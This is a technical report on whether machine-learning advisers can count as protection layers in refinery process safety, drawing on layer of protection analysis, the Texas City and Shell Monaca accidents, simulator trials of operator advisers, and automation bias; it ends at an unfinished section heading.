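Here F is the frequency of the initiating event and each P belongs to one layer. In an invented example, a fault that could overfill a vessel happens once every 10 years. The operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm in time on 1 occasion in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails on 1 occasion in 100. The vessel then overflows with a frequency of

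0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. The inputs are rough, usually good only to the nearest factor of 10.

Suppose the company's target for this accident is once in 100,000 years, so the plant falls short by a factor of 10. A second shutdown function needs its own sensor, logic and valve, and perhaps an outage to install them, whereas the refinery may already own an adviser. Someone will be tempted to count the adviser as a protection layer that fails 1 time in 10, which meets the target on paper.

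Multiplying is correct only if the layers fail independently. The general rule for two layers is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) uses a layer's ordinary failure rate for the probability that it fails after another layer has failed. If a stuck level meter keeps the operator from getting an alarm, and the shutdown reads the same meter, the probability that the shutdown also fails is close to 1 instead of 0.01.

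### What a layer has to prove

The method accepts a safeguard as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective safeguard can stop the accident being analysed in time when it works as designed. Hydrocarbon Processing's *US Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024) recounts that Toledo's safety instrumented systems and relief valves were not effective against a liquid overflow. Hazard analysis teams already require independence when they count layers. An auditable safeguard has tests and records that an outsider can use to confirm its failure rate.

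Auditing a person's response is difficult. To show with 95 percent confidence that a response fails less than 1 time in 10, a site needs 29 consecutive trials without a failure. The plant in the example would need 290 years to collect 29 real upsets, so the evidence has to come from drills and simulators. That evidence applies only to the conditions in which the site ran them. If the site later adds an adviser to the console, the earlier drills no longer represent the way operators work.

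The consultant R. M. Modi explains in *Integrate people into process safety* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) that IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires companies to consider the operator's role when they design, analyse and validate these systems. In the risk calculation, an operator's wrong or late action can be the initiating event, and an operator's response to an alarm can be a protection layer. A person can also form part of a safety instrumented function, as when someone has to press the shutdown button.

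IEC 61511 also limits the credit for a layer in the ordinary control system to a risk reduction of no more than 10, unless the company builds that system to the safety standard. This limit applies to a DCS alarm and the operator's response to it. The company may count at most two such layers in one scenario, and only one if a control system failure started the scenario. To claim more for an alarm, it has to engineer the sensor, the alarm and the response as a safety function. An adviser that gets its data from the DCS deserves no more credit than the alarm.

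### Why the adviser is not another factor of 10

An adviser helps with only some of the reasons an operator's response can fail. In an invented example, the response fails in 100 of 1,000 upsets without an adviser. The adviser reads the same level meter as the alarm and corrects nine out of ten wrong diagnoses.

| Reason the response fails | Failures without adviser | Failures with adviser |
|---|---|---|
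| Level meter is wrong, so no alarm sounds | 20 | 20 |
| Operator mistakes the cause | 30 | 3 |
| Operator knows the cause but acts too late, or the valve sticks | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 73 |

The response now fails 7.3 percent of the time, and the vessel overflows about once in 13,700 years. With the claimed factor of 10, it would overflow once in 100,000 years. An adviser that never got the cause wrong would still leave 70 failures per 1,000. An earlier warning would help more, because it would also prevent some of the late responses. If it halved the late responses, 48 failures per 1,000 would remain. That improvement of about a factor of two would be worth having, but the plant would still need the second shutdown.

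An adviser can also make the operator's response worse. Suppose its display shows nothing unusual while the vessel fills, and an operator who has come to rely on it dismisses the level alarm as false. If this makes the response fail 3 times in 10, the calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.0003 per year, and the risk has tripled. The automatic shutdown is as reliable as before, but three times as many upsets reach it.

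A real adviser would probably help in some upsets and mislead in others. If the failure rate is 7.3 percent when it helps and 30 percent when it misleads, the average returns to the original 10 percent when it misleads in about 12 percent of upsets. Above that, the plant would be safer without it. Conditions are most likely to fall outside the model's training data during upsets, so a site can't assume the adviser will mislead in fewer than 12 percent of them.

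Bad advice can also start an accident. Suppose an operator follows a wrong recommendation once every 20 years and causes the same overfilling. That operator is poorly placed to notice the mistake, so suppose the response fails half the time. These upsets add 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.00025 per year, which is two and a half times the original risk. A team that counts the adviser only as a safeguard will miss this added risk, because it comes from an initiating event that the adviser helped cause.

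An adviser could earn credit of its own if it read separate instruments and warned a separate person, who could close the feed without the board operator's agreement. Even then, its recall would limit the credit. With 85 percent recall and a person who responds correctly 9 times in 10, the layer works 0.85 × 0.9, or 76.5 percent, of the time, which reduces risk by a factor of about four. To reach a factor of 10 with a person who responds correctly 95 percent of the time, the model would have to catch nearly 95 percent of real events, and the site would have to prove that recall on events that hardly ever happen.

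### One level reading at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, explosions at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were starting up a raffinate splitter, a distillation tower that separates ingredients of gasoline. According to BP's own *Texas City investigation report*, pressure in the tower rose past the setting of the relief valves, which released hydrocarbons into a blowdown drum. The drum could not handle the flow, and liquid and vapor escaped. The vapor most likely caused the explosions when it ignited.

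CSB's 2007 investigation found that the level transmitter covered only about the bottom ten feet of the roughly 170-foot tower. The crew had filled the tower beyond that range, as crews often did during start-ups. The transmitter calculated the level from the weight of liquid its float displaced, so the reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. It showed about 8 feet, and slowly dropping, when the real level was around 158 feet. One high-level alarm had sounded hours earlier and stayed on. A separate high-level switch, which should have triggered another alarm, did not work.

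Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. The operator, a supervisor checking the same screen and a trend graph would all have given the same answer because they all depended on one transmitter. A machine learning adviser that used that transmitter's reading as its measure of level would have given the same answer too. It might have made matters worse, because the operator could have mistaken its forecast of a falling level for independent confirmation.

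Even a rare shared fault can account for most joint failures. In the invented example, the operator and the shutdown both fail on 1 upset in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01). Now suppose both layers depend on one transmitter that misleads them on 1 upset in 200. The chance that both fail rises to about 6 in 1,000, so the vessel overflows about six times as often, although each layer seems almost as reliable as before when tested alone.

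The plant had the information to contradict the level transmitter. Feed had flowed into the tower for about three hours while almost nothing left it. The CSB criticized the control screen for not showing the flows in and out together or calculating how much liquid the tower held. An adviser could do that calculation continuously and warn when the result disagreed with the transmitter, but so could a few lines of ordinary code, without any training data. Either would add some independence, because the flow meters can be right when the level transmitter is wrong.

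BP also operated and partly owned the Toledo refinery at the time of the 2022 fire, and CSB revisited the Texas City findings in its Toledo report. At Toledo, too, a level meter gave a wrong reading because the liquid was lighter than the one it was set up for. If a hazard analysis team listed the sensors behind each protection layer, including the adviser, it would see where several layers depend on the same instrument.

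### Eleven controls at Monaca

Shell Polymers Monaca, a plant in Pennsylvania, heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene for plastics. The process also produces coke, which collects in a large vertical pipe called a coke trap. Nobody had cleaned the traps since the plant opened in 2022, and in April 2025 Shell decided to clean all seven. Workers finished the one on Furnace 5 on June 3, when four other furnaces were already making gas again, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026).

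For the cleaning, Shell had closed two motor-operated valves in series between Furnace 5 and the quench tower, a downstream vessel that all the working furnaces fed. One valve was on the furnace side and the other on the tower side. While either stayed shut, flammable gas could not flow back from the tower to Furnace 5, where pilot flames were burning.

On June 4 a process control engineer who had never done the job had to open the tower-side valve. The fullest account of the mistake is *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), a summary of CSB's report on Bureaucracy Times, a blog with no named authors. The engineer worked through a screen of the safety instrumented system that showed three valves, with tags ending in 511, 512 and 513. When the engineer switched the system to its debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top, where the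 furnace-side valve was, and the engineer opened that valve instead. An alarm reported that a valve was moving, but its description differed from the expected valve's only in the last digit. The operators knew that a valve was due to open and acknowledged the alarm. Somebody then opened the intended valve too.

With both valves open, gas flowed back into the furnace. *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell's ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026) reports that more than 600 pounds accumulated there. The gas ignited at about 2:20 p.m., six minutes after the command to the wrong valve, and blew out a wall of the firebox. Nobody was hurt, but 15 employees had to evacuate, and rescuers had to free a contractor from an elevator beside the furnace. There was no exclusion zone because Shell did not class the work as a start-up or an abnormal situation. Shell put the damage at $95 million.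 *Shell Cracker Blast* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports an OSHA fine of $26,480.

Shell's process hazard analysis had identified backflow of gas as a possible cause of a fatal explosion, and the company relied on 11 controls to prevent it. As gHale explains in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (2026), all 11 were administrative, so they worked only if managers and workers knew Shell's policies and followed them. CSB found that the employees had not had adequate training and were unaware of the company's safety rules for the operation.

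This is also a common-cause failure, although no instrument broke, because a crew that does not know the rules can defeat all 11 controls at once. If the controls were treated as independent layers that each fail 1 time in 10, the formula would put the chance of all 11 failing at 1 in 100 billion. None of the accounts suggests that Shell made this calculation. According to Bureaucracy Times, an earlier risk analysis had named two safeguards against the explosion, the operators' response to a high-methane alarm and a start-up procedure. On the day of the accident, the alarm was suppressed and the crew was using a different procedure, so both safeguards were certain to fail.

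Linde's furnace design included a system of keys that prevented anyone from opening the valves in the wrong order, and automatic closure of the furnace-side valve when conditions indicated backflow. Shell had not set up these protections for the step in which workers reopen the two valves. Its hazard analysis team had judged the cost of further engineering controls "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction".

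Shell had carried out essentially the same operation 19 times without an accident, which may have seemed to support that judgement. But a procedure that fails 1 time in 10 has a 14 percent chance of getting through 19 attempts without a failure, and at 95 percent confidence, 19 successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 1 in 7. A similar number of good outcomes in a trial of an adviser deserves the same caution.

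CSB often recommends choosing safeguards by the hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard above engineered protection, and engineered protection above procedures. CSB's *Williams Case Study* (2016) drew that lesson from a ruptured heat exchanger at a plant in Geismar, Louisiana. CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommends that Shell find every scenario in the unit's hazard analysis that has only administrative controls, and add an engineered control or a safer design to those that could cause death, serious injury or major damage. Advice to an operator is an administrative control, at the same level of the hierarchy as the 11 administrative controls that failed.

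### Which of the Monaca failures advice could have caught

The wrong valve was the error that software could most plausibly have caught. A program tracking the crew's progress through the procedure could have shown "furnace-side valve opening, tower-side valve expected" before anyone opened the other valve. A fixed rule comparing valve positions with the procedure would have been enough. A model trained on the valve movements in the 19 earlier operations might also have flagged the unusual order, but with so few examples it might flag harmless variations too.

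Whether the message would have helped depends on who saw it and how quickly. The engineer was working in the safety system, while the operators received the alarm at their own console. Someone would also have had to notice the message, reach the engineer and close a large valve within the six minutes. The message would most likely have helped before the second valve started to open, when the engineer could have stopped without any harm. After that, people would have had to act on the warning before the gas caused harm.

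Software could also have found some of the weaknesses weeks earlier, when nobody was in a hurry. A search of the alarm database could have listed descriptions that differ by only one digit. Comparing the hazard analysis with the list of suppressed alarms could have shown that the methane alarm was on both. A language model might speed up this work where a site's documents describe the same alarm differently, and an engineer could check each result against the original. A mistake by the software would then waste an hour of someone's time rather than lead to the loss of a furnace.

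A live adviser might have detected rising methane even with the alarm suppressed, because suppressing an alarm normally leaves the measurement in place. But operators often suppress alarms because the reading is unreliable in a particular operating state. If that was the reason at Monaca, the adviser would have received the same unreliable reading.

No adviser could have made up for the missing interlocks. The hazard analysis team already knew that backflow could kill people, so another warning would have added nothing. The team had decided that engineered protection was not worth its cost. After the explosion, Shell added logic that keeps the tower-side valve shut if the furnace-side valve is open by mistake, whether or not anybody reads a tag correctly. It also moved the job to a local panel and wrote a step-by-step procedure.

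### Machine learning inside the shutdown system

If an interlock is so much better than advice, a company might consider putting the model inside the interlock. The argument for this is that a conventional trip usually compares a measurement with a fixed limit, and some dangers do not show up in any single measurement. A model could combine several readings, or watch a camera for a vapor cloud, and act without waiting for a person.

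How the model connects to the existing trip makes a large difference. Take the automatic shutdown that fails 1 time in 100 and add a model with 85 percent recall:

- If either can shut the process down, both have to miss the event. With truly independent sensors and logic, the failure probability falls to 0.01 × 0.15, or 0.0015.
- If both have to agree, which a company might want in order to avoid needless shutdowns, either can block the response. The failure probability rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.85), or about 0.16, which is 16 times worse than with no model.

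Letting either one act would also cause needless shutdowns. Even the strictest of the hypothetical models in the earlier false-alert table would cause 1.6 a year. Each shutdown would lead to another start-up, and Texas City's tower overflowed during a start-up.

Proving how rarely an adviser fails is a bigger obstacle. To show with 95 percent confidence that a function fails less than 1 time in 100, engineers need 299 trials that resemble the real event, all without a failure. For a conventional trip, they can instead test the sensor, logic and valve separately and collect failure rates for each. A neural network has no comparable parts. Once trained and frozen, it normally gives the same output for the same input, but a small change in the input can produce an unexpected result, and engineers can't test every combination of inputs. Some AI systems can give different outputs for the same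 input, which Havtil notes will make them harder to qualify, validate and maintain.

DNV's review for Havtil concluded that AI is unlikely to be used in pure safety functions any time soon because the standards for them demand so much proof. It allowed that, in the longer term, safety functions that AI activates may supplement human intervention. Havtil's call for independent detection is based on DNV's main argument, that no one can rely on software to find an unsafe condition it helped to create. A safety function that acts on its own measurements meets this requirement, but a second model trained on the same historian data does not, even if it comes from a different vendor.

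DNV's rule is easiest to apply where stopping the process makes it safe, such as shutting off the feed to an overfilling vessel. Havtil describes a grey area of complex functions that have to keep working to maintain safety. One example is a drilling vessel holding its position over a well, where switching off the thrusters creates a new emergency. Independent detection is harder for these functions, with or without AI. The review suggests that the industry look into automatic detection of unsafe conditions caused by AI, because people find it difficult to monitor a complex system whose limits they do not understand.

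The general standards for functional safety, which covers equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, are changing slowly. IEC 61508, the parent of IEC 61511, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct software faults at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI by how it is used, from software that can make decisions inside a safety function to software isolated well enough to have no effect on one. A middle group covers software outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. An adviser whose messages influence a credited operator response belongs in this group, even if it isn't connected to a valve.

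A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which is intended to set them. Even with general requirements in place, a refinery would still have to show that its own model is as reliable as claimed on its own unit. The sensible course for refineries is to keep machine learning out of the shutdown function and use it to advise operators before a shutdown becomes necessary.

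### Keeping the adviser apart from control and shutdown

A safe arrangement starts with data that flow one way. The DCS sends readings to the historian, the historian sends a copy to a server outside the control network, and the adviser reads the copy. Firewall rules can block traffic in the other direction. A data diode blocks it in hardware, usually with a light source at one end of a fibre and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. The adviser should get copies of readings from the safety instrumented system the same way, with no login to the system itself.

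In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance favours sending data out of the control network over giving an AI system standing access to that network. It also asks operators to keep people responsible for decisions and plan for the AI's failure, and warns against letting large language models make safety decisions. The agencies were concerned mainly with attackers, who could use an adviser's connection to get in, but a link that only sends data out also protects the plant against the adviser's own faults.

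An adviser behind a data diode cannot put its messages on the DCS alarm list, so they go on another screen, which the operator may not look at during an alarm flood. Products that appear on the ordinary console, as Honeywell's does at Port Arthur, avoid this problem but may depend on software permissions to keep the adviser away from the controls. A site that relies on these permissions should test them by trying to write a value from the adviser's account, and repeat the test after every upgrade. It should also disconnect the adviser while the plant is running steadily and confirm that nothing else changes.

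Software that can carry out an action once the operator approves it has a write path by design, so the hazard analysis should treat it as part of the control system, with its own ways of starting an upset. The DCS can limit how far any one command moves a valve or a setting, whether a person or software sends it. This is useful even for a read-only adviser, because the one-way cable keeps the adviser from sending a wrong value to the valve but doesn't keep the operator from typing it in.

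Maintenance of the shutdown system should also stay independent. A dangerous fault in a shutdown valve can stay hidden until someone tests the valve. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ per year and engineers test the valve every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. With one fault every 50 years and a yearly test, that is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or the 1 in 100 in the invented example. If a manager extends the test interval to three years because a prediction model classifies the valve as healthy, the probability rises to 3 in 100 and the vessel overflows three times as often, unless the model can detect the hidden faults.

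Before lengthening a test interval, the team can run the LOPA with the adviser switched off and the longer interval entered. If the plant misses its target, the company should keep the yearly test. The same calculation shows whether a plant with no adviser needs a second shutdown function. If it does, buying an adviser is not a reason to cancel that function.

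## How operators perform with an adviser, tested in simulators

A site can credit an adviser with lowering risk only if operators respond better with it than without it. Real upsets are too rare and dangerous to use for this comparison, so researchers simulate them. A team from the Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations ran one of the most detailed trials, with 92 volunteers operating a simulated formaldehyde plant. The team published the results in several papers, which are inconsistent on some of the main findings.

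### Four groups and three upsets

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and has 80 alarms, some of them deliberate nuisances. Each participant had three screens: an overview of the plant, a detailed diagram of one section, and a support screen with the alarm list and trend graphs. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe how the team split the volunteers into four equal groups with different kinds of support:

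| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Colour-coded by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Colour-coded by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Colour-coded by priority | On screen | Yes |

Only the comparison between groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the adviser. Groups 2 and 4 also differ in where people read their procedures.

After 30 to 45 minutes of training, everyone faced the same three upsets in the same order, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

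1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the flow of nitrogen into the tank stopped. Pressure fell as the pump drew methanol out, which could let in air or make the tank collapse. The participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that took about two minutes to start, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.
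3. A temperature controller failed, and so did its manual control. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to fix the fault outside, and keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute. This upset came with an alarm flood.

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with some doctoral students and professors among them. Their average age was 25.

### A model of the plant that recommends the next step

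*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the adviser's two parts. The first is a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that connects faults, valve settings, flows and pressures to outcomes such as a collapsed tank. The team worked out most of these probabilities from the physical equations of the process. The diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps.

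It detects a fault by finding readings that do not belong together. For a set of observations e₁ to eₙ, the measure of conflict is

conf = log { [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × ... × P(eₙ)] / P(e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ) }

The numerator is how often the observations would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they actually do. In an invented example, the nitrogen control is in automatic 95 percent of the time, the flow is low 2 percent of the time, and both happen together only 0.1 percent of the time. The measure is log(0.019 / 0.001), or about 2.9. Any positive value counts as a conflict. The software then adds possible faults to the list of observations. A failed control valve is rare but nearly always comes with a low flow, so adding it makes the measure negative, and the software reports that fault.

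To choose a response, the diagram calculates the expected utility of each possible action a:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here h is an outcome, P(h | e) is its probability given the observations, and U is its value, which for an accident is a cost. The team put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. The software recommends the action with the highest total.

The diagram works in intervals, so in the first upset it could only recommend a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The second part of the adviser, a set of reinforcement learning agents trained to keep the process close to its targets, proposed an exact value of 5.6. The screen showed the exact value only if it fell inside the diagram's interval, and otherwise showed the interval. This check keeps out-of-range values from the agents off the screen, but it cannot catch a mistake in the diagram.

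The team found it infeasible to model the whole plant, so it modelled the tank for the first two upsets and built a separate, smaller model for the third. The adviser was therefore tested only on faults its designers had prepared it for, on a simulator that ran on the same kind of equations as the diagram, and an adviser in a refinery would have neither advantage.

### Faster reactions, and little help in the alarm flood

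Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared people who had the adviser with people who had only on-screen procedures. They measured reaction time, the time to the first manual step, and response time, the time to the main corrective action. In the third upset, there was nothing to correct from the control room, so response time was the time to the last adjustment before the temperature spiked.

| Upset | Reaction without adviser | Reaction with adviser | Response without adviser | Response with adviser |
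|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| 2 | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
| 3 | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The differences in reaction time in the first two upsets, and in response time in the second, are hard to explain by chance. The other three differences could be due to chance. The adviser named the fault and the remedy, sometimes before the first alarm, so people could skip searching the procedures.

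*Managing the unexpected* analyses 87 of the participants across all four groups, using two statistical models to estimate the probability that they brought the plant under control. In the first upset nearly everyone succeeded. In the second, a Bayesian network (a probability model like the influence diagram, but without the decisions) gave probabilities of 0.69 for group 1, 0.87 for group 2, 0.86 for group 3 and 0.91 for group 4. Most of the gain came with the colour-coded alarms, and the adviser added a little.

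For the alarm flood, the two models disagree:

| Estimated probability of success, third upset | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (adviser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The logistic regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so its estimates move steadily in one direction from group 1 to group 4. They can hardly show that group 2 did best, even if it did. The network can assign each group its own value, so its estimates are probably the better guide here. They indicate that people with prioritized alarms and a paper booklet did better than people with the adviser.

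That gap is also uncertain. If 0.52 and 0.31 were simple shares of about 22 people each, the 95 percent range for the difference would run from 7 points in favour of the adviser to 49 points against it. A direct test of groups 3 and 4 in the third upset found only that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. Prioritizing the alarms, however, significantly reduced failures in the flood, which is another reason for a site to clean up its alarm list first.

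The paper makes 96 comparisons between groups. Even if no kind of support had any effect, about five of them would look significant at the usual 5 percent level. The reductions in reaction time in the first two upsets are far too large to be due to chance, but borderline results deserve little weight.

### Three accounts of workload and awareness

The papers differ most on how the adviser affected workload and situation awareness. Participants rated their workload after each upset on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the adviser reduced workload, but the overall index did not differ significantly between the groups, and only frustration fell. With six ratings, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will differ significantly by chance. Smartwatches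 on 31 of the participants recorded a lower heart rate with the adviser, at the edge of significance, and no clear difference in skin temperature or sweating.

Participants rated their own situation awareness after each upset, and the groups' ratings did not differ. A researcher also tested their awareness by asking three questions during the upset and scoring the answers from 1 to 5. People with the adviser scored significantly lower overall on this test, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues attribute to over-reliance.

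The two groups did not answer the same questions, however. In the wording Amazu and colleagues published, people without the adviser had to say which alarm to check first and why an alarm had sounded, while people with it had to say what the adviser's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. People with the adviser also got their first question as early as the second minute, and the others got theirs around the sixth, according to another of the team's papers, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). The researchers who scored the answers could see who had the adviser.

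The third question, "what do you think will change in the system?", was the same for everyone and came after the participant had acted. People with the adviser scored significantly lower on it too. This is the best evidence in these papers that the adviser reduced people's understanding, since they had taken the right action but were less able to explain what it would do.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two groups and contradicts itself. The abstract and conclusion report that situation awareness rose with the adviser, but the results and discussion report that both awareness scores were lower. The discussion also says the adviser group performed better overall, while the results section reports the opposite. The comparison averages all three upsets into one number per person, so a gain in the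 easy upsets and a loss in the flood would partly cancel out. The results section is closer to the data and agrees with Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

The eye-tracking results fit either interpretation. People with the adviser looked at the suggestion box more than at the procedures, held their gaze longer, made smaller and slower eye movements and had smaller pupils. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as focused attention and a less demanding task. But someone who had stopped scanning the rest of the plant might show much the same pattern, and these participants opened fewer of the detailed plant diagrams.

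Amazu and colleagues, in the paper on interfaces, asked people how well the procedures had supported them. The average rating over the three upsets was 4.1 out of 5 for group 2, which had prioritized alarms and paper procedures, and 3.8 for group 4. Group 2's lead came from the first two upsets. In the flood, group 1 gave the highest rating. The question was about the procedures, which some people in group 4 hardly used because they had the adviser, so the ratings do not contradict the faster reactions.

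### Missed suggestions and a blue button

The researchers also recorded problems. Several participants did not notice the adviser's suggestion straight away, and some skipped steps while following it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures because they were familiar. Others tried to follow the procedures and the advice together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the adviser. Some used it only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure.

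In the third upset, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the others, but none of them managed to. The adviser first recommended taking manual control of the cooling water, which could not work because the script had disabled that control. This may partly explain why the adviser helped less in this upset.

One participant accidentally shut down the plant when trying to close a diagram, because the "close" and emergency shutdown buttons were both blue. This one case is enough to show that the buttons need to look different.

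The researchers recommend that operators try to solve the problem themselves first and ask for the adviser's suggestion only if they need it. This might protect their understanding, but it would give up much of the speed that was the adviser's clearest benefit. This approach would also suit guidance better than prediction, since a forecast is useless if operators don't see it until they ask. A site could test both arrangements on its simulator before choosing.

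### Predicting failure from an operator's behaviour

*Managing the unexpected* also used the console records to predict which participants would fail, so that help could arrive in time. The Bayesian network used quantities that a DCS could log, such as the numbers of alarms raised, alarms acknowledged and diagrams opened. It was 89.5 percent accurate, against about 72 percent for always predicting success. In an average test set, the network found about 18 of 23 failures and wrongly flagged three or four of 59 successes.

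The number of alarms predicted success best, followed by which upset occurred. The kind of support an operator had mattered little in the network but more in the logistic regression. Reaction time, which the adviser improved most, did not help predict success. Faster reactions alone therefore do not show that an adviser prevents accidents.

The number of alarms is partly a result of failing, because an operator who is losing control of the reactor sets off more of them. The counts also cover the whole upset, while a live warning would have to rely on the first few minutes. Abbas and colleagues came closer to a live warning by applying a hidden Markov model to the running log of plant readings and operator actions. They report 95.8 percent accuracy in the alarm flood, and in the examples they show, the model forecasts failure well in advance. The researchers built and tested both models on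 the same volunteers, so neither result shows how a model would perform with experienced operators, who behave differently at a console.

### What students and small groups can show

A trial with about 21 people per group can detect a large effect, such as a drop in reaction time from four and a half minutes to one, but it is much less able to detect differences in failure rates. If half of the people without an adviser fail, a trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement only if the adviser cuts failures to about 11 percent. Detecting a drop from 50 to 35 percent just as reliably would require about 170 people per group.

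The results are harder to apply to working operators because the participants were students. They had at most 45 minutes of training on the plant, so an adviser that told them which valve to open supplied knowledge that a working operator would already have. The gain in speed on routine faults would probably be smaller in a real control room. Experienced operators might also notice bad advice more often, or might trust the adviser more after a year of good advice. The trial could not test either possibility, since the participants were students who had first used the adviser that day. The upsets also came in a fixed order from easy to hard, so the effects of difficulty can't be separated from those of practice and tiredness.

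The researchers list most of these limits. Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier trial with similar ones, in which 32 graduate students used software to identify the right abnormal procedure in a nuclear plant. They made 25 percent fewer errors and took 25 percent less time. The trial did not measure situation awareness.

### The assistant that Equinor rejected

Equinor, Norway's largest oil and gas company, tested a control room assistant with its own operators in a simulator. The assistant's decisions were not reliable enough, Equinor's head of human factors, Jan Tore Ludvigsen, said in *AI on human terms*, an article from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil). The company then ended the project. Equinor has more than 150 AI tools on its register, and Ludvigsen sees clear benefits in maintenance and well planning, but he thinks the uncertainty still outweighs the benefits for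 safety-critical work in control rooms.

Equinor has not published the number of operators, the upsets it staged, the error rate or the standard the assistant had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell how often the assistant was wrong or whether the operators caught its mistakes. The case still shows that simulator tests can lead a company to stop a project before the software reaches a live console. The Torino trial could not have produced this result, because its adviser had a model built for each upset. It tested how people use advice that is mostly right, while Equinor also found out how often the advice was worth following.

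A live pilot, such as the one at Port Arthur, provides different evidence from a simulator study. The operators are professionals on a real shift, the instruments drift and freeze, and nobody knows when the next upset will come. A pilot shows whether the data feed stays up and whether people look at the screen at four in the morning. But the company has to wait for upsets to happen, and it cannot see how the same upset would have gone without the adviser. It also cannot create a dangerous upset or deliberately give the crew bad advice.

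In a simulator, the company can do both, and repeat the same upset with one crew after another. But participants know they are being tested, so they expect trouble within minutes and watch closely for it. A simulator therefore probably produces fewer of the mistakes that come from months of quiet shifts. It also tends to supply clean data. It makes sense to use the simulator first, to find out whether the advice is good enough and whether operators catch it when it is not, and then run a pilot to see what happens in ordinary use.

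### Language-model assistants

Trials of language-model assistants have mostly tested the software without operators. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connects OpenAI's GPT-4o to a reactor test rig. The model's summaries quoted readings correctly, and it noticed impossible data that the researchers had inserted, such as negative flow rates. The researchers conclude that the model can improve operators' decisions, but they tested only what the model wrote.

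*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), by physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, describes a planned laboratory test followed by a pilot in a detector's control room. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the team would compare how quickly operators detect problems with and without the assistant. The ratings would reveal poor suggestions but not problems on which the assistant made no suggestion, because operators would have nothing to rate. Operators who accept a wrong suggestion will also tend to mark it as correct.

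### Following bad advice and trusting silence

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it, takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, such as draining a vessel when the remedy is to close a valve upstream. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the software did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks with older kinds of automation. It also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis.

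It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In a control room, checking advice often means opening several diagrams or sending someone outside, which is another reason to show contrary readings next to the recommendation.

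It is uncertain how strongly automation bias affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much less of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias.

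Board operators are trained and have a strong interest in the outcome, so they may be less prone to automation bias than the Torino students. But the studies of experts mostly concern a single decision with time to think, while an alarm flood requires many decisions in little time. A history of false alarms can also lead operators to ignore good advice. A site therefore has to test its own operators with its own adviser.

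### A trial with correct, wrong and missing advice

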